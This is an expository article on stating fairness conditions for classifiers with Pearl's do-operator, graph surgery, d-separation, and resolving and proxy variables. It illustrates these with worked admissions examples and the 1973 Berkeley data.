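# Stating fairness conditions on classifiers with Pearl's do-operator and graph surgery

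## Causal graphs and what it means to set a variable

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as applicants to admit or reject, or loans to grant or refuse. Most classifiers learn their rule from records of past decisions, which often contain discrimination. Machine learning researchers have therefore proposed many conditions for a classifier to count as fair with respect to a protected attribute, such as sex or race, on which decisions should not wrongly depend. Since 2017 some of these conditions have used the do-operator, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for what would happen if someone set a variable to a chosen value from outside. Roughly, these require the distribution of the classifier's decisions to stay the same whichever value one gives to the protected attribute, or to a stand-in for it such as a first name.

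Older fairness conditions compare rates computed directly from the data, and these rates can mislead. In *Capuchin*, Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) discuss graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, when 44.3% of male applicants and 34.6% of female applicants were admitted. Women had tended to apply to departments with lower acceptance rates, and within departments the figures slightly favoured women. The overall rates alone cannot show whether the university treated women's applications less favourably or women applied more often to departments that rejected more people. Distinguishing these explanations requires an account of how gender comes to be connected with admission, which a causal graph can represent.

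### Equations and arrows

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable's value from its direct causes and independent noise. For variables V₁, …, Vₙ the equations have the form

Vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, Uᵢ),

where paᵢ stands for the direct causes of Vᵢ, its parents, and the noise term Uᵢ for everything else that bears on Vᵢ. The equals sign works in one direction only. Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*, a survey from 2009, illustrates this with a disease x and a symptom y that follows the equation y = βx + u. Algebra allows the rearrangement x = (y − u)/β, but a reader who took that for a causal equation would conclude that symptoms bring on diseases. The geneticist Sewall Wright, who wrote models of this kind in the 1920s, added a diagram with arrows to rule that reading out.

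Salimi and colleagues draw such a diagram for part of a college's admissions process. The example below uses invented numbers and is small enough to work through by hand. Gender G is the protected attribute (S in general formulas), H is a hobby, D is the department an applicant chooses and Ŷ is the classifier's output. The noise terms are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

| Variable | Parents | Takes the value 1 when | Resulting probability of the value 1 |
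|---|---|---|---|
| G, gender (1 = man, 0 = woman) | none | U_G < 0.5 | 0.5 |
| H, hobby (1 = plays chess) | G | U_H < 0.2 + 0.6G | 0.8 for men, 0.2 for women |
| D, department (1 = computer science, 0 = the other department) | G, H | U_D < 0.1 + 0.4G + 0.4H | 0.9 for men who play chess, 0.5 for men who do not and for women who do, 0.1 for women who do not |
| Ŷ, decision (1 = admit) | H, D | U_Y < 0.4 + 0.4H − 0.2D | 0.4 + 0.4h − 0.2d |

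The causal graph for these equations has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect: G → H, G → D, H → D, H → Ŷ and D → Ŷ. The arrows form no cycles, so the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.

As Pearl stresses, a missing arrow in a causal graph is a stronger claim than an arrow, because it rules out any direct influence, while an arrow only allows for one, which may be weak or even zero. The graph above has no arrow from G to Ŷ because the admissions office in Salimi and colleagues' example anonymises gender. The noise terms are also assumed to be independent, which means that no factor outside the graph affects more than one variable inside it. That would be hard to believe of a real college, where grades and test scores affect both the department an applicant picks and the decision. Salimi and colleagues say that they show only a tiny fragment of the true graph. The objection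 does not apply to the decision in the invented version, because the classifier there uses only hobby, department and a random draw of its own.

When the noise terms are independent and the graph has no cycles, the joint distribution of all the variables splits into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents only:

Pr(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ Pr(vᵢ | paᵢ).

For the admissions example this gives

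Pr(g, h, d, ŷ) = Pr(g) · Pr(h | g) · Pr(d | g, h) · Pr(ŷ | h, d).

The chain rule of probability gives a similar product for any four variables in any order, but its last factor here would be Pr(ŷ | g, h, d). The graph has no arrow from G to Ŷ, so g drops out of that factor. The missing arrow also reduces the number of free parameters needed for four yes-or-no variables from 15 to 11. Multiplying the factors gives the share of applicants who are men, play chess, apply to computer science and get in, which is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.216.

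### Reading independence off the graph

The factorisation implies that some variables are independent of others, and a test called d-separation identifies these independences from the graph alone. The test uses paths, which are routes along the arrows in either direction, and how the arrows meet at each variable on a path.

In a chain, i → m → j, the two ends are dependent, but knowing m removes the dependence along that path. The same holds for a fork, i ← m → j, where m is a common cause. The admissions graph contains the fork D ← H → Ŷ. Chess players apply to computer science more often and also get in more often, so department and decision would be dependent even if the classifier did not use department.

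A collider, i → m ← j, behaves in the opposite way. Its ends can be independent but become dependent once m is known. When two fair coins are tossed, learning how one fell gives no information about the other. But if a witness reports that at least one coin shows tails, then heads on the first means the second must be tails, while tails on the first leaves the second at even odds. Pearl (2009), in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of *Causality*, gives the example of a graduate school that admits people with either high grades or special musical talent. Even if the two are unrelated in the general population, they are negatively correlated among the school's students, because a student with low grades must have been admitted for musical talent.

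A set Z of variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has nothing downstream of it in Z. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, then Z d-separates X from Y, and X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that factorises along the graph.

Four paths connect gender with the decision in the admissions graph:

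- G → H → Ŷ
- G → D → Ŷ
- G → H → D → Ŷ
- G → D ← H → Ŷ

The set {H, D} blocks all of these paths. On the last path, conditioning on D opens the collider, but conditioning on H closes the path again because H is the middle of the fork D ← H → Ŷ. Men and women with the same hobby and department are therefore admitted at the same rate. Conditioning on D alone leaves G → H → Ŷ open and, by opening the collider, adds a second open path through H. Among computer science applicants, about 88% of the men and 56% of the women play chess, so the classifier admits 55.1% of those men and 42.2% of those women even though gender is not an input.

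Variables that are d-separated in a graph are always independent, but variables that are not d-separated are dependent only in *almost* all distributions that fit the graph. Inferring a graph from data therefore requires the converse assumption, called faithfulness, that the data show no independence beyond those the graph implies. Faithfulness fails, for example, if we change the last equation so that computer science lowers the chance of admission by 0.375 instead of 0.2. The share who play chess is 0.6 higher among men than among women, which raises men's admission rate by 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The share who apply to computer science is 0.64 higher among men, which lowers their admission rate by 0.375 × 0.64 = 0.24. Both sexes are then admitted at a rate of exactly 41.25%, so gender and decision are independent even though three of the four paths between them are open (the collider at D blocks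 the fourth).

The usual defence of faithfulness, which Pearl's chapter repeats, is that such a cancellation requires precisely tuned numbers and so is unlikely in practice. This argument is persuasive for rainfall or disease but less so for classifiers, because a developer who trains a program to produce equal admission rates is tuning it for just this kind of cancellation.

### Three ways to write an intervention

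The do-operator describes what would happen if someone intervened, whereas everything so far has described what one would see in the records. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, defines the simplest case, in which an outside force sets one variable to a fixed value and leaves all other mechanisms unchanged. He defines this intervention using equations, then shows how it changes the distribution and the graph. For example, do(D=1) is the intervention that puts every applicant into computer science.

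We replace the equation for D with D = 1. The equations for G, H and Ŷ stay the same, but the department value in the equation for Ŷ is now always 1.

Setting D removes every arrow into D from the graph, here G → D and H → D. The arrow D → Ŷ remains because the classifier still uses department. In the textbook chapter *The Effects of Interventions*, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) call this removal a kind of surgery on the model, and "graph surgery" is now a common name for it.

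In the product, the factor Pr(d | g, h) drops out, and the rest stands:

Pr(g, h, ŷ | do(D=1)) = Pr(g) · Pr(h | g) · Pr(ŷ | h, D=1).

For a set X of variables that an intervention fixes at the values x, the general formula is

Pr(v | do(X=x)) = ∏ Pr(vᵢ | paᵢ), with the product running over the variables outside X.

This formula, the truncated factorisation, applies to every v that agrees with x; any other v has probability zero. The resulting distribution is called the interventional distribution. Dividing the original joint probability by the factors that belong to X gives the same result.

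The three forms agree because the arrows into D and the factor Pr(d | g, h) both describe D's equation. The arrows show which variables appear in the equation, and the factor gives how often it yields each value. Setting D replaces the equation with a constant, which has no inputs, so no arrows into D remain. The constant takes its value with probability 1, so the factor can be dropped.

Pearl credits earlier researchers with treating an intervention this way. By his account, the economists Robert Strotz and Herman Wold proposed "wiping out" equations in 1960, James Robins gave an equivalent formula in 1986, and Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines worked out the consequences for graphs in 1993. The 1995 paper uses set(x) and a small check mark over the x, not the symbol do. Machinelearning's *Do operator*, a wiki page, reproduces a footnote from *Causality* that traces do(x)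 to a 1992 paper by Moisés Goldszmidt and Pearl. *Causality* uses do(x), as the fairness literature now does.

The definition assumes what Pearl calls autonomy, meaning that one can change a single mechanism without disturbing the others. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell describe this as the absence of side effects and give an example where it fails. A drug may affect recovery differently in patients who have to take it against their religious objections than in patients who simply receive it. In the admissions example, using do(D=1) means assuming that applicants sent to computer science keep their hobbies and that the classifier weighs hobbies as before. If many applicants would withdraw instead, the model needs another variable for withdrawal.

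A shift changes a variable from outside but is not an intervention in this sense, because it adds an amount to the variable's equation and keeps the equation in force. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, study how much rejected borrowers would have to change to get a loan, and one of their measures uses shifts. If a shift raises a borrower's income, the usual causes of income still affect it, and the rise also changes whatever depends on income, such as the debt ratio. Under do(income = x), the downstream effects still occur, but the usual causes no longer affect income, and everyone has income x.

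### Seeing computer science and setting it

The probability Pr(Ŷ=1 | D=1) describes the applicants who chose computer science. The probability Pr(Ŷ=1 | do(D=1)) describes all applicants, in a world where they all apply to computer science. The classifier treats a given person identically in both cases, and only the mix of people differs, as the weights in this table show.

| Applicants | Share of all applicants, Pr(g, h) | Chance of choosing computer science | Share among those who chose it, Pr(g, h \| D=1) | Chance of admission in computer science |
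|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men who play chess | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| Men who do not | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Women who play chess | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| Women who do not | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.2 |

Half of all applicants choose computer science, so the fourth column is the product of the second and third columns divided by 0.5. To get the observed admission rate, one weights the chances of admission by the shares among those who chose the department:

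Pr(Ŷ=1 | D=1) = 0.72 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.2 + 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.528.

Under the intervention the factor Pr(D=1 | g, h) is gone, and with it the self-selection. The weights are the shares of all applicants:

Pr(Ŷ=1 | do(D=1)) = 0.40 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.2 + 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.40.

The gap of 0.128 comes entirely from chess. Of those who chose computer science, 82% play chess, compared with 50% of all applicants, and playing raises the chance of admission by 0.4, which gives a gap of 0.32 × 0.4 = 0.128. Observing that someone applied to computer science is evidence about whether they play chess, but assigning them to computer science is not. Pearl's chapter illustrates this with a garden sprinkler that runs mostly in the dry seasons. A neighbour who finds it on can infer that it has probably not rained, but one who has just turned it on cannot.

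Conditioning on a variable and setting it can lead to opposite conclusions. The observed admission rate is 0.528 in computer science and 0.472 in the other department, so computer science looks easier to get into. Setting the department gives admission rates of 0.40 for computer science and 0.60 for the other department. For any given applicant, applying to computer science lowers the chance of admission by 0.2, as the classifier's equation specifies.

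The original example contains two slips. The formula that Salimi and colleagues print for the observed probability omits the division by the probability of choosing computer science. With the numbers above, it would give 0.264, which is the share of applicants who both choose computer science and get in. They also describe the surgery as deleting the arrow from gender to department, but their own definition removes every arrow into the variable, so the arrow from hobby to department must be deleted too.

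Setting gender gives the same probabilities as observing it, because G has no parents and the surgery removes no edges. Pr(Ŷ=1 | do(G=1)) therefore equals Pr(Ŷ=1 | G=1). The probability that Ŷ=1 is 0.556 for men and 0.444 for women.

Observing and setting can also occur in one expression. The conditional interventional probability Pr(Y | do(V=v), Z=z) is the probability of Y among the cases that show Z=z after someone has set V to v. With everyone in computer science, the classifier would admit 52% of men and 28% of women:

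Pr(Ŷ=1 | do(D=1), G=1) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52,

Pr(Ŷ=1 | do(D=1), G=0) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.28.

Among the men and women who chose the department, the admission rates were 55.1% and 42.2%. This observed gap of about 13 points is little more than half the 24-point gap under the intervention. The observed gap is smaller because of the collider. Women who choose computer science are far more likely to play chess than women in general, so they resemble the men there more than they otherwise would. Comparing admission rates within the department would therefore understate how differently the classifier treats men and women as groups when self-selection is removed.

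These interventional figures depend on the graph as well as on the data. Suppose the arrow between hobby and department ran the other way, because applicants who settle on computer science then take up chess. The four variables could have exactly the same joint distribution, so no amount of data on them could show which way the arrow points. But setting D=1 would now change how many people play. With 88% of men and 56% of women playing, Pr(Ŷ=1 | do(D=1)) would be 0.487 instead of 0.40. Choosing between the two graphs requires outside knowledge, for instance that most applicants took up their hobbies years before they applied.

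The calculation was also easy because the data include both parents of D. If a parent is missing from the data, adjustment formulas and a set of rules called the do-calculus can sometimes still give the answer.

### Interventions and individual counterfactuals

The truncated factorisation gives the effect of an intervention on a population, but it is harder to determine what would have happened to a particular person. Pearl's chapter shows this with a trial in which half the treated patients and half the untreated patients die. Joe took the treatment and died, and we want to know whether he would have lived without it. In one model, the treatment has no effect on anyone, so Joe would have died anyway. In another, half the patients die if and only if they are treated, and the other half die if and only if they are not, so Joe would have lived. Both models give the same frequencies in the trial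 and the same predictions for how many patients would die if doctors treated everyone or no one.

The admissions example has the same gap. Suppose a woman who plays chess applied to computer science and got in, and we want to know whether she would have got into the other department. Pearl's method for such questions has three steps. Abduction uses the known facts to narrow down the noise. Since she got in, her U_Y was below 0.6. Action replaces the equation for the department with D = 0. Prediction then solves the altered model. A chess player gets into the other department if U_Y is below 0.8, and hers is below 0.6, so she would certainly have got in.

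Suppose a slightly different classifier treats computer science applicants as before, but admits applicants to the other department when U_Y is *above* 0.6 − 0.4H. Every observational and interventional probability stays the same. This applicant would now have needed a U_Y above 0.2 to be admitted to the other department, and we know from her actual admission only that her U_Y was below 0.6. The probability that she would have been admitted there therefore drops from 1 to 2/3.

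Pearl's chapter orders the three kinds of question by the knowledge needed to answer them. Predicting from observations requires a joint distribution. Predicting the effects of interventions also requires a causal graph, and answering counterfactuals about individuals requires some knowledge of the equations or the noise. Salimi and colleagues call do(D=cs), where "cs" means computer science, a counterfactual, but Pearl would call it an intervention. The distinction matters in practice because an engineer can read the equation for Ŷ from the classifier, but nobody can read the equations for how people acquire hobbies or choose departments. Counterfactual fairness compares each person's decision with the one that person would have received under a different gender. This requires assumptions about those equations, which a condition on Pr(Ŷ | do(G=g)) does not need.

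## Placing the classifier in the graph and labelling the variables

The admissions graph already contained the classifier's decision, Ŷ, but a modeller usually starts with a graph of the applicants alone (here G → H, G → D and H → D) and has to add the classifier. Someone must then judge which paths from the protected attribute to the decision are acceptable.

### The classifier as a node

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) draw the classifier's output as a node that has the classifier's inputs as parents and has no children. If a classifier reads hobby (H) and department (D), the only arrows at its output Ŷ are H → Ŷ and D → Ŷ. Ŷ has no children because the output comes after everything the classifier reads. A refused loan may lower someone's income next year, but next year's income is a different variable from the income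 on the application form.

Because developers built the classifier, they know the equation for Ŷ and can check it by running the program on any combination of inputs, including combinations that no applicant has. This advantage does not extend to the final decision if an admissions officer can overrule the program. The officer's decision is then another node with its own causes, and a conclusion about whether Ŷ is fair does not apply to it.

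Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, turn this step into a general construction, the augmented graph. They take a graph over S and the features, add the node Ŷ, and draw an arrow into it from every variable already there. If v stands for the values of all those variables, the joint density is

f(v, ŷ) = f(v) · f(ŷ | v).

The factor f(v) describes the people and comes from data, while f(ŷ | v) is the classifier. The true label Y does not appear in this graph and is used only in training, to help set the classifier's parameters. A modeller can therefore learn the graph of the people before any classifier exists and add Ŷ later. Zuo and colleagues prove that the construction remains valid when the direction of some edges in the original graph is unknown.

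In the admissions example, the augmented graph has an extra arrow G → Ŷ. This is harmless when computing probabilities, because the classifier can give gender zero weight. But some fairness definitions depend only on which paths exist, and under those definitions every classifier in an augmented graph would have a direct path from S. For these definitions, the graph should include arrows into Ŷ only from the inputs the program reads.

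### Judging Ŷ by a graph for Y

The label Y is the outcome in the training records, such as a past committee's decision or whether a borrower repaid. A classifier learns to predict Y, but using one graph for both Y and the prediction can be misleading. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) shows that predictions can be unfair even when the labels are fair.

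In one example, human reviewers score the résumés of people with degrees in mathematics or statistics. The reviewers value both degrees at 5 points, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men hold 80% of the mathematics degrees and women hold 80% of the statistics degrees. A developer trains a model to predict the scores from the degree alone, minimising the mean squared error. The best model gives each degree the average score of its holders, which is 5 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 5.6 for mathematics and 4.4 for statistics.

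An auditor who had accepted degree as a reasonable criterion after looking at the graph for the reviewers' scores would have to pass the model, because gender → degree → Ŷ is the only path left. Yet the model marks down statistics degrees only because most statisticians are women. With equal numbers of men and women, the effect of gender through degree is zero for the reviewers and 0.72 points for the model. The total gap between the sexes falls from 2 points to 0.72, so anyone who compared only the totals would conclude that the model was an improvement.

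The problem can also arise when the labels are fair. In another example from Ashurst and colleagues, a model predicts the result of a final music exam from an initial test. Regardless of gender, 95% of high-aptitude students pass the exam, compared with 5% of the others. The initial test is biased. All high-aptitude men pass it, but only 90% of high-aptitude women do, and 5% of low-aptitude students of either sex pass. If the model must predict either pass or fail, its best rule is to repeat the test result, which means predicting a pass for 52.5% of men and 47.5% of women. The graph has no directed path from gender to Y, but it has a directed path from gender to Ŷ through the test (gender → test → Ŷ).

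A judgement about the paths into Y is therefore not enough to decide which paths into Ŷ are fair. That also depends on which variables the classifier takes as input and what its developers trained it to predict.

### Resolving variables and the sceptical default

Kilbertus and colleagues use Berkeley's 1973 graduate admissions to introduce their labels. According to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of the applications.

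| Department | Men who applied | Women who applied | Share of men admitted | Share of women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

Women had higher admission rates than men in four of the six departments but a much lower rate overall. About 51% of the men and 7% of the women had applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. The University of Pennsylvania also gives averages that weight each department by its total number of applicants, so the weights are the same for both sexes. These averages are 39% for men and 43% for women.

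The causal graph for this case has the paths gender → department → admission and gender → admission. In Pearl's reading, the question is whether gender affects admission other than through the choice of department. Kilbertus and colleagues follow this reading and call department a resolving variable, meaning one that S influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Salimi and colleagues call such a variable admissible.

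With this label goes a sceptical default: every path from S to the decision is suspect unless a resolving variable lies on it. The definition uses directed paths, which follow the arrows in their own direction all the way. A variable V exhibits *unresolved discrimination* if

- V is not itself a resolving variable, and
- at least one directed path from S to V has no resolving variable between its ends.

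In the Berkeley example, the path from gender to admission through department is acceptable, but a direct arrow from gender to admission would count as unresolved discrimination, whichever sex it favoured. In department A, it appears to favour women. But we can't read the direct effect straight off the table. If something outside the graph affects both the choice of department and admission, comparing men and women within a department gives a distorted answer. This happened in the admissions example, where the gap within computer science was 13 points instead of 24.

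The definition of unresolved discrimination applies to features as well as decisions, so a developer can use it before building a classifier. If department is a resolving variable in the admissions example and hobby is not, then hobby exhibits unresolved discrimination because of the arrow G → H. A classifier that uses hobby as an input also exhibits it, through the path G → H → Ŷ.

Kilbertus and colleagues relate two special cases to older conditions. With no resolving variables, the definition forbids every directed path from S to Ŷ, which resembles demographic parity, the requirement that Ŷ be independent of S. With the true label Y as the only resolving variable, S may affect Ŷ only through Y. This resembles equalised odds, which requires Ŷ to be independent of S among people with the same Y. The two conditions are not equivalent in either case. For example, if S and a feature have a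 common cause, a classifier that uses the feature can fail demographic parity even though no directed path leads from S to Ŷ.

### Proxies and the benevolent default

The sceptical default can be very demanding, because sex or race may influence almost everything on an application form and a developer would have to defend each item. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore offer a benevolent default, which allows every path from S to the decision unless it runs through a proxy. Formally, any variable downstream of S can be a proxy if the modeller labels it as one. In practice they mean an observable, clearly defined variable that is strongly correlated with S but should not affect the decision, such as a name or a person's visual features.

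A variable V exhibits *potential proxy discrimination* if

- V is not itself a proxy, and
- at least one directed path from S to V has a proxy between its ends.

The word "potential" is needed because influences along different paths can cancel. Suppose the proxy is a first name that affects some feature, and the classifier takes both as inputs. The developer can tune the classifier so that its direct use of the name offsets the name's influence through the feature. The paths through the proxy still exist, but changing the name would not change the distribution of decisions. A condition stated with the do-operator tests this overall influence, which a list of paths cannot do.

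Here is how the labels work out in the admissions example.

| Default | Labels | Suspect paths from G to Ŷ |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | no resolving variable | G → H → Ŷ; G → D → Ŷ; G → H → D → Ŷ |
| Sceptical | department resolving | G → H → Ŷ |
| Sceptical | hobby resolving | G → D → Ŷ |
| Sceptical | hobby and department resolving | none |
| Benevolent | no proxy | none |
| Benevolent | hobby a proxy | G → H → Ŷ; G → H → D → Ŷ |

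The two defaults conflict on the path G → H → D → Ŷ if the college labels department as resolving and hobby as a proxy. The path is allowed under the sceptical default because it passes through department, but forbidden under the benevolent default because it passes through hobby. Neither definition has a rule for a path with both labels, so the college has to decide whether a choice of department is still legitimate when it results from playing chess.

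The defaults also differ when someone forgets a label. A missing resolving label raises a false alarm, which the developer has reason to investigate, whereas a missing proxy label lets the path pass and gives nobody a reason to check it. More surprisingly, the benevolent definition accepts a direct arrow S → Ŷ, because the path has no intermediate variable that could be a proxy. A classifier that openly adds points for men would therefore pass. Closing this gap requires treating S itself as something to set, which raises the question of whether anyone can meaningfully set a person's sex or race.

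### Who decides the label

Kilbertus's doctoral thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), gives a hiring example. The law may forbid an employer to discriminate by country of origin, but the employer may reasonably require certain language skills, which depend on where people grew up. The graph has the path country of origin → language → decision. If the job is interpreting, language is a resolving variable and the decision shows no unresolved discrimination. If the job is stacking shelves and hardly anyone needs to speak, the employer has no good reason to label language as resolving, and without that label the same path is unresolved discrimination. One could also label language a proxy for origin, as the 2017 paper does with the languages people speak at home, and the path would then be potential proxy discrimination as well. The graph, the classifier and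 the data could be identical in all these cases.

The labels therefore cannot come from the data alone. Salimi and colleagues leave the labelling to the users of their system and make the list of admissible variables part of the problem definition. Kilbertus leaves it to modellers and stakeholders. For educational and psychological tests, according to *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026), it requires substantive and normative judgements about what the test measures and how people will use it.

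In American employment law, a court may make the final decision on how to label a variable. *PopResume* (2026) explains that a plaintiff in a disparate impact case first shows a gap between groups, often with the four-fifths rule, which compares the groups' selection rates. (Berkeley's overall figures would fail this test, since 34.6% is only 78% of 44.3%.) Liability then depends on whether the gap arises through business necessity or redlining, which correspond roughly to resolving variables and proxies.

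Leaving the labelling to the developer alone would be unwise. A developer can make any classifier that does not take S as an input pass the sceptical test by labelling all its inputs as resolving.

Even the department label at Berkeley is open to dispute. Kilbertus remarks in a footnote that treating only direct effects as discriminatory is a strong normative statement, because departments may have followed discriminatory policies or been hostile to women. If that is why women stayed away from some departments, labelling department choice "resolving" excuses what an inquiry should examine. *Causal Humility* (2026) lists the meaning that analysts assign to variables and pathways as a source of instability in causal fairness claims. "Choice of department" might record what applicants wanted to study or where they expected to be welcome.

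Ashurst and colleagues point out that the 2017 paper does not explain how to tell whether a variable is a proxy. They suggest a partial check, which compares the effect of S on Ŷ through the variable with its effect on Y through the same variable. Through degree, gender had an effect of 0.72 points on the model's score and none on the reviewers' score, so degree acted as a proxy for gender in the model. The check is useful where Y is a fair benchmark. If past reviewers had marked statistics down because women studied it, the two effects could be equal and the check would find nothing.

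### Why the data cannot replace the graph

Even once the labels are settled, unresolved discrimination cannot in general be detected from the records without the graph. An observational criterion is a condition that depends only on the joint distribution of S, the features, Y and the classifier's output. Kilbertus and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that, even with the resolving variables given, no such criterion can in general determine whether the best possible predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination. The same holds for the best predictor among those that satisfy equalised odds.

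The proof consists of two structural models with the same joint distribution. They come from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which used them to show the limits of observational criteria, including its own. Here S and Y take the values −1 and 1, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability.

| Variable | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
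| S | −1 or 1 with equal probability | −1 or 1 with equal probability |
| X₁ | normal with variance 1; mean S + 1 with probability σ(2S), otherwise S − 1 | S + X₂ |
| Y | 1 with probability σ(2X₁), otherwise −1 | 1 with probability σ(2S), otherwise −1 |
| X₂ | X₁ − S | normal with mean Y and variance 1 |
| Best unconstrained score | X₁ | S + X₂ |
| Best score under equalised odds | X₂ | X₂ |

Suppose Y records whether a borrower repays. In Model A, X₁ could be wealth, which differs between groups and directly determines the chance of repayment. In Model B, group membership affects repayment by some other route, and X₂, which could be the borrower's financial activity, reflects repayment.

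The two models give the same distribution. In Model B, X₁ equals S plus a normal variable with mean Y, so within each group it is a mixture of normals centred on S + 1 and S − 1, with the same weights as in Model A. The chance of repayment given S and X₂ also matches. A borrower with S = 1 and X₂ = 0.5, for example, has X₁ = 1.5, so Model A gives a repayment chance of σ(3), about 95%. In Model B, the group's odds of repayment are e², about 7.4 to 1. An X₂ of 0.5 is e times as likely for someone who repays as for someone who does not, so the odds rise to e³, about 20 to 1, or 95% again. Since X₂ = X₁ − S in both models, the rest of the distribution agrees too.

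Kilbertus and colleagues now label X₁ as resolving. In Model A the best score is computed from X₁, so every path from S to the score passes through a resolving variable. In Model B the best score is computed from S and X₂, so the paths S → Ŷ and S → Y → X₂ → Ŷ are unresolved.

This part of the argument is weaker than it looks. The score appears as X₁ in the proof for both models because S + X₂ equals X₁. But if the program in Model B took X₁ as its input, the resolving variable would block every path there too. The difference in the verdicts therefore depends on which variables the program takes as input, and its developer knows that without a graph of the borrowers.

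The score under equalised odds avoids the difficulty because the program reads only X₂ in both models. Let Y be the only resolving variable. In Model B, the only directed path from S to the score is S → Y → X₂ → Ŷ, and Y blocks it. In Model A, the paths S → X₂ → Ŷ and S → X₁ → X₂ → Ŷ both avoid Y, so the score exhibits unresolved discrimination. The program, the labels and the data are the same in both models, and only the graph of the borrowers differs.

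The two graphs imply different independences, so they can share a distribution only if faithfulness fails, and it fails in both models. Model A has an arrow from S to X₂, but S and X₂ are independent among people with the same Y because the direct influence of S exactly offsets its influence through X₁. Model B has an arrow from S to Y, but S and Y are independent given X₁. If the data were faithful to the true graph, their independences would determine that graph except for the direction of some arrows, which would be enough to tell the models apart.

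Kilbertus and colleagues expect violations of faithfulness whenever people design predictors. In Model A, for example, a lender computes X₂ by subtracting group membership from wealth to satisfy equalised odds, a step that Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination". A program that learns graphs by assuming faithfulness would find S and X₂ independent given Y and omit the arrow between them, even though S appears directly in the equation for X₂.

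## Choosing between the protected attribute and its proxies

A classifier that openly adds points for men passes the benevolent default but would fail a condition that sets gender itself. In the admissions example, a college could set gender (G), or label hobby (H) a proxy for gender and set that instead. The table gives the admission rates four classifiers would produce.

| Classifier | Chance of admission | Rate if everyone is a man / a woman | Rate if everyone plays chess / no one does |
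|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 + 0.4H − 0.2D | 55.6% / 44.4% | 66% / 34% |
| Heavier penalty for computer science | 0.4 + 0.4H − 0.375D | 41.25% / 41.25% | 53.75% / 28.75% |
| Bonus for men | 0.4 + 0.2G | 60% / 40% | 50% / 50% |
| Department only | 0.6 − 0.2D | 43.6% / 56.4% | 46% / 54% |

The classifier with the heavier penalty has equal rates when the college sets gender, yet playing chess still raises the rate by 25 points. The classifier with the bonus for men has equal rates when the college sets hobby. Neither condition implies the other. Equal rates under do(G=g) support the claim that gender makes no difference to the admission rate across all routes combined, while equal rates under do(H=h) support only the same claim about hobby. The claim about gender is useful only if setting a person's gender is meaningful, which critics have denied for two different reasons.

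### "No causation without manipulation"

In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland reported that he and Donald Rubin had made up the motto "no causation without manipulation", as Greiner recounts in *Causation and Manipulation*. By that motto, sex and race cannot be causes unless they can be manipulated.

1. Only something that could, in principle, be a treatment in an experiment is a cause.
2. In an experiment, the same person could have received either treatment.
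3. Nobody can give an applicant a different sex or race and still have the same applicant.
4. Therefore sex and race are not causes, and differences between groups are only associations.

The words "in principle" allow for experiments that would be unethical or far too expensive, but they do not make attributes count as causes. The online notes *Causes* quote a 2003 report in which Holland describes causes as "experiences that units undergo and not attributes that they possess". On this view, a student can do well in an exam because a teacher coached her, but "she did well because she is a woman" only describes how women's results compare with men's.

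One could try to avoid premise 3 by imagining a change before birth, to a fetus's genes and to the mother who carries it. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) set this possibility aside in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* because no court or social scientist has such a procedure in mind when asking about discrimination.

For the admissions classifier, the objection affects the interpretation of the figures more than the figures themselves. Observing gender can replace setting it here, so someone who agrees with Holland can accept 55.6% and 44.4% as rates and refuse only to call the difference an effect. The same substitution works when a condition sets gender and hobby together:

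Pr(Ŷ | do(G=g), do(H=h)) = Pr(Ŷ | do(H=h), G=g).

The right-hand side sets everyone's hobby and then compares the men with the women, so nobody's gender has to change. The substitution requires that gender share no causes with the other variables. It would fail for race in a graph where ancestry affects both race and neighbourhood.

Epidemiologists have taken a similar approach to race in regressions. In *Rejoinder*, VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) sought to interpret such regressions causally without imagining an intervention that alters race. They assume that one can conceive of changing socioeconomic conditions even if one cannot conceive of changing race. If a regression controls for those conditions, and the data include whatever else would distort the comparison, its coefficient for race describes the gap that would remain if the Black population had the same distribution of those conditions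 as the white population. The coefficient therefore has a causal meaning, but the intervention is on the conditions rather than on race. Its meaning also depends on whether the regression controls for conditions early or later in life.

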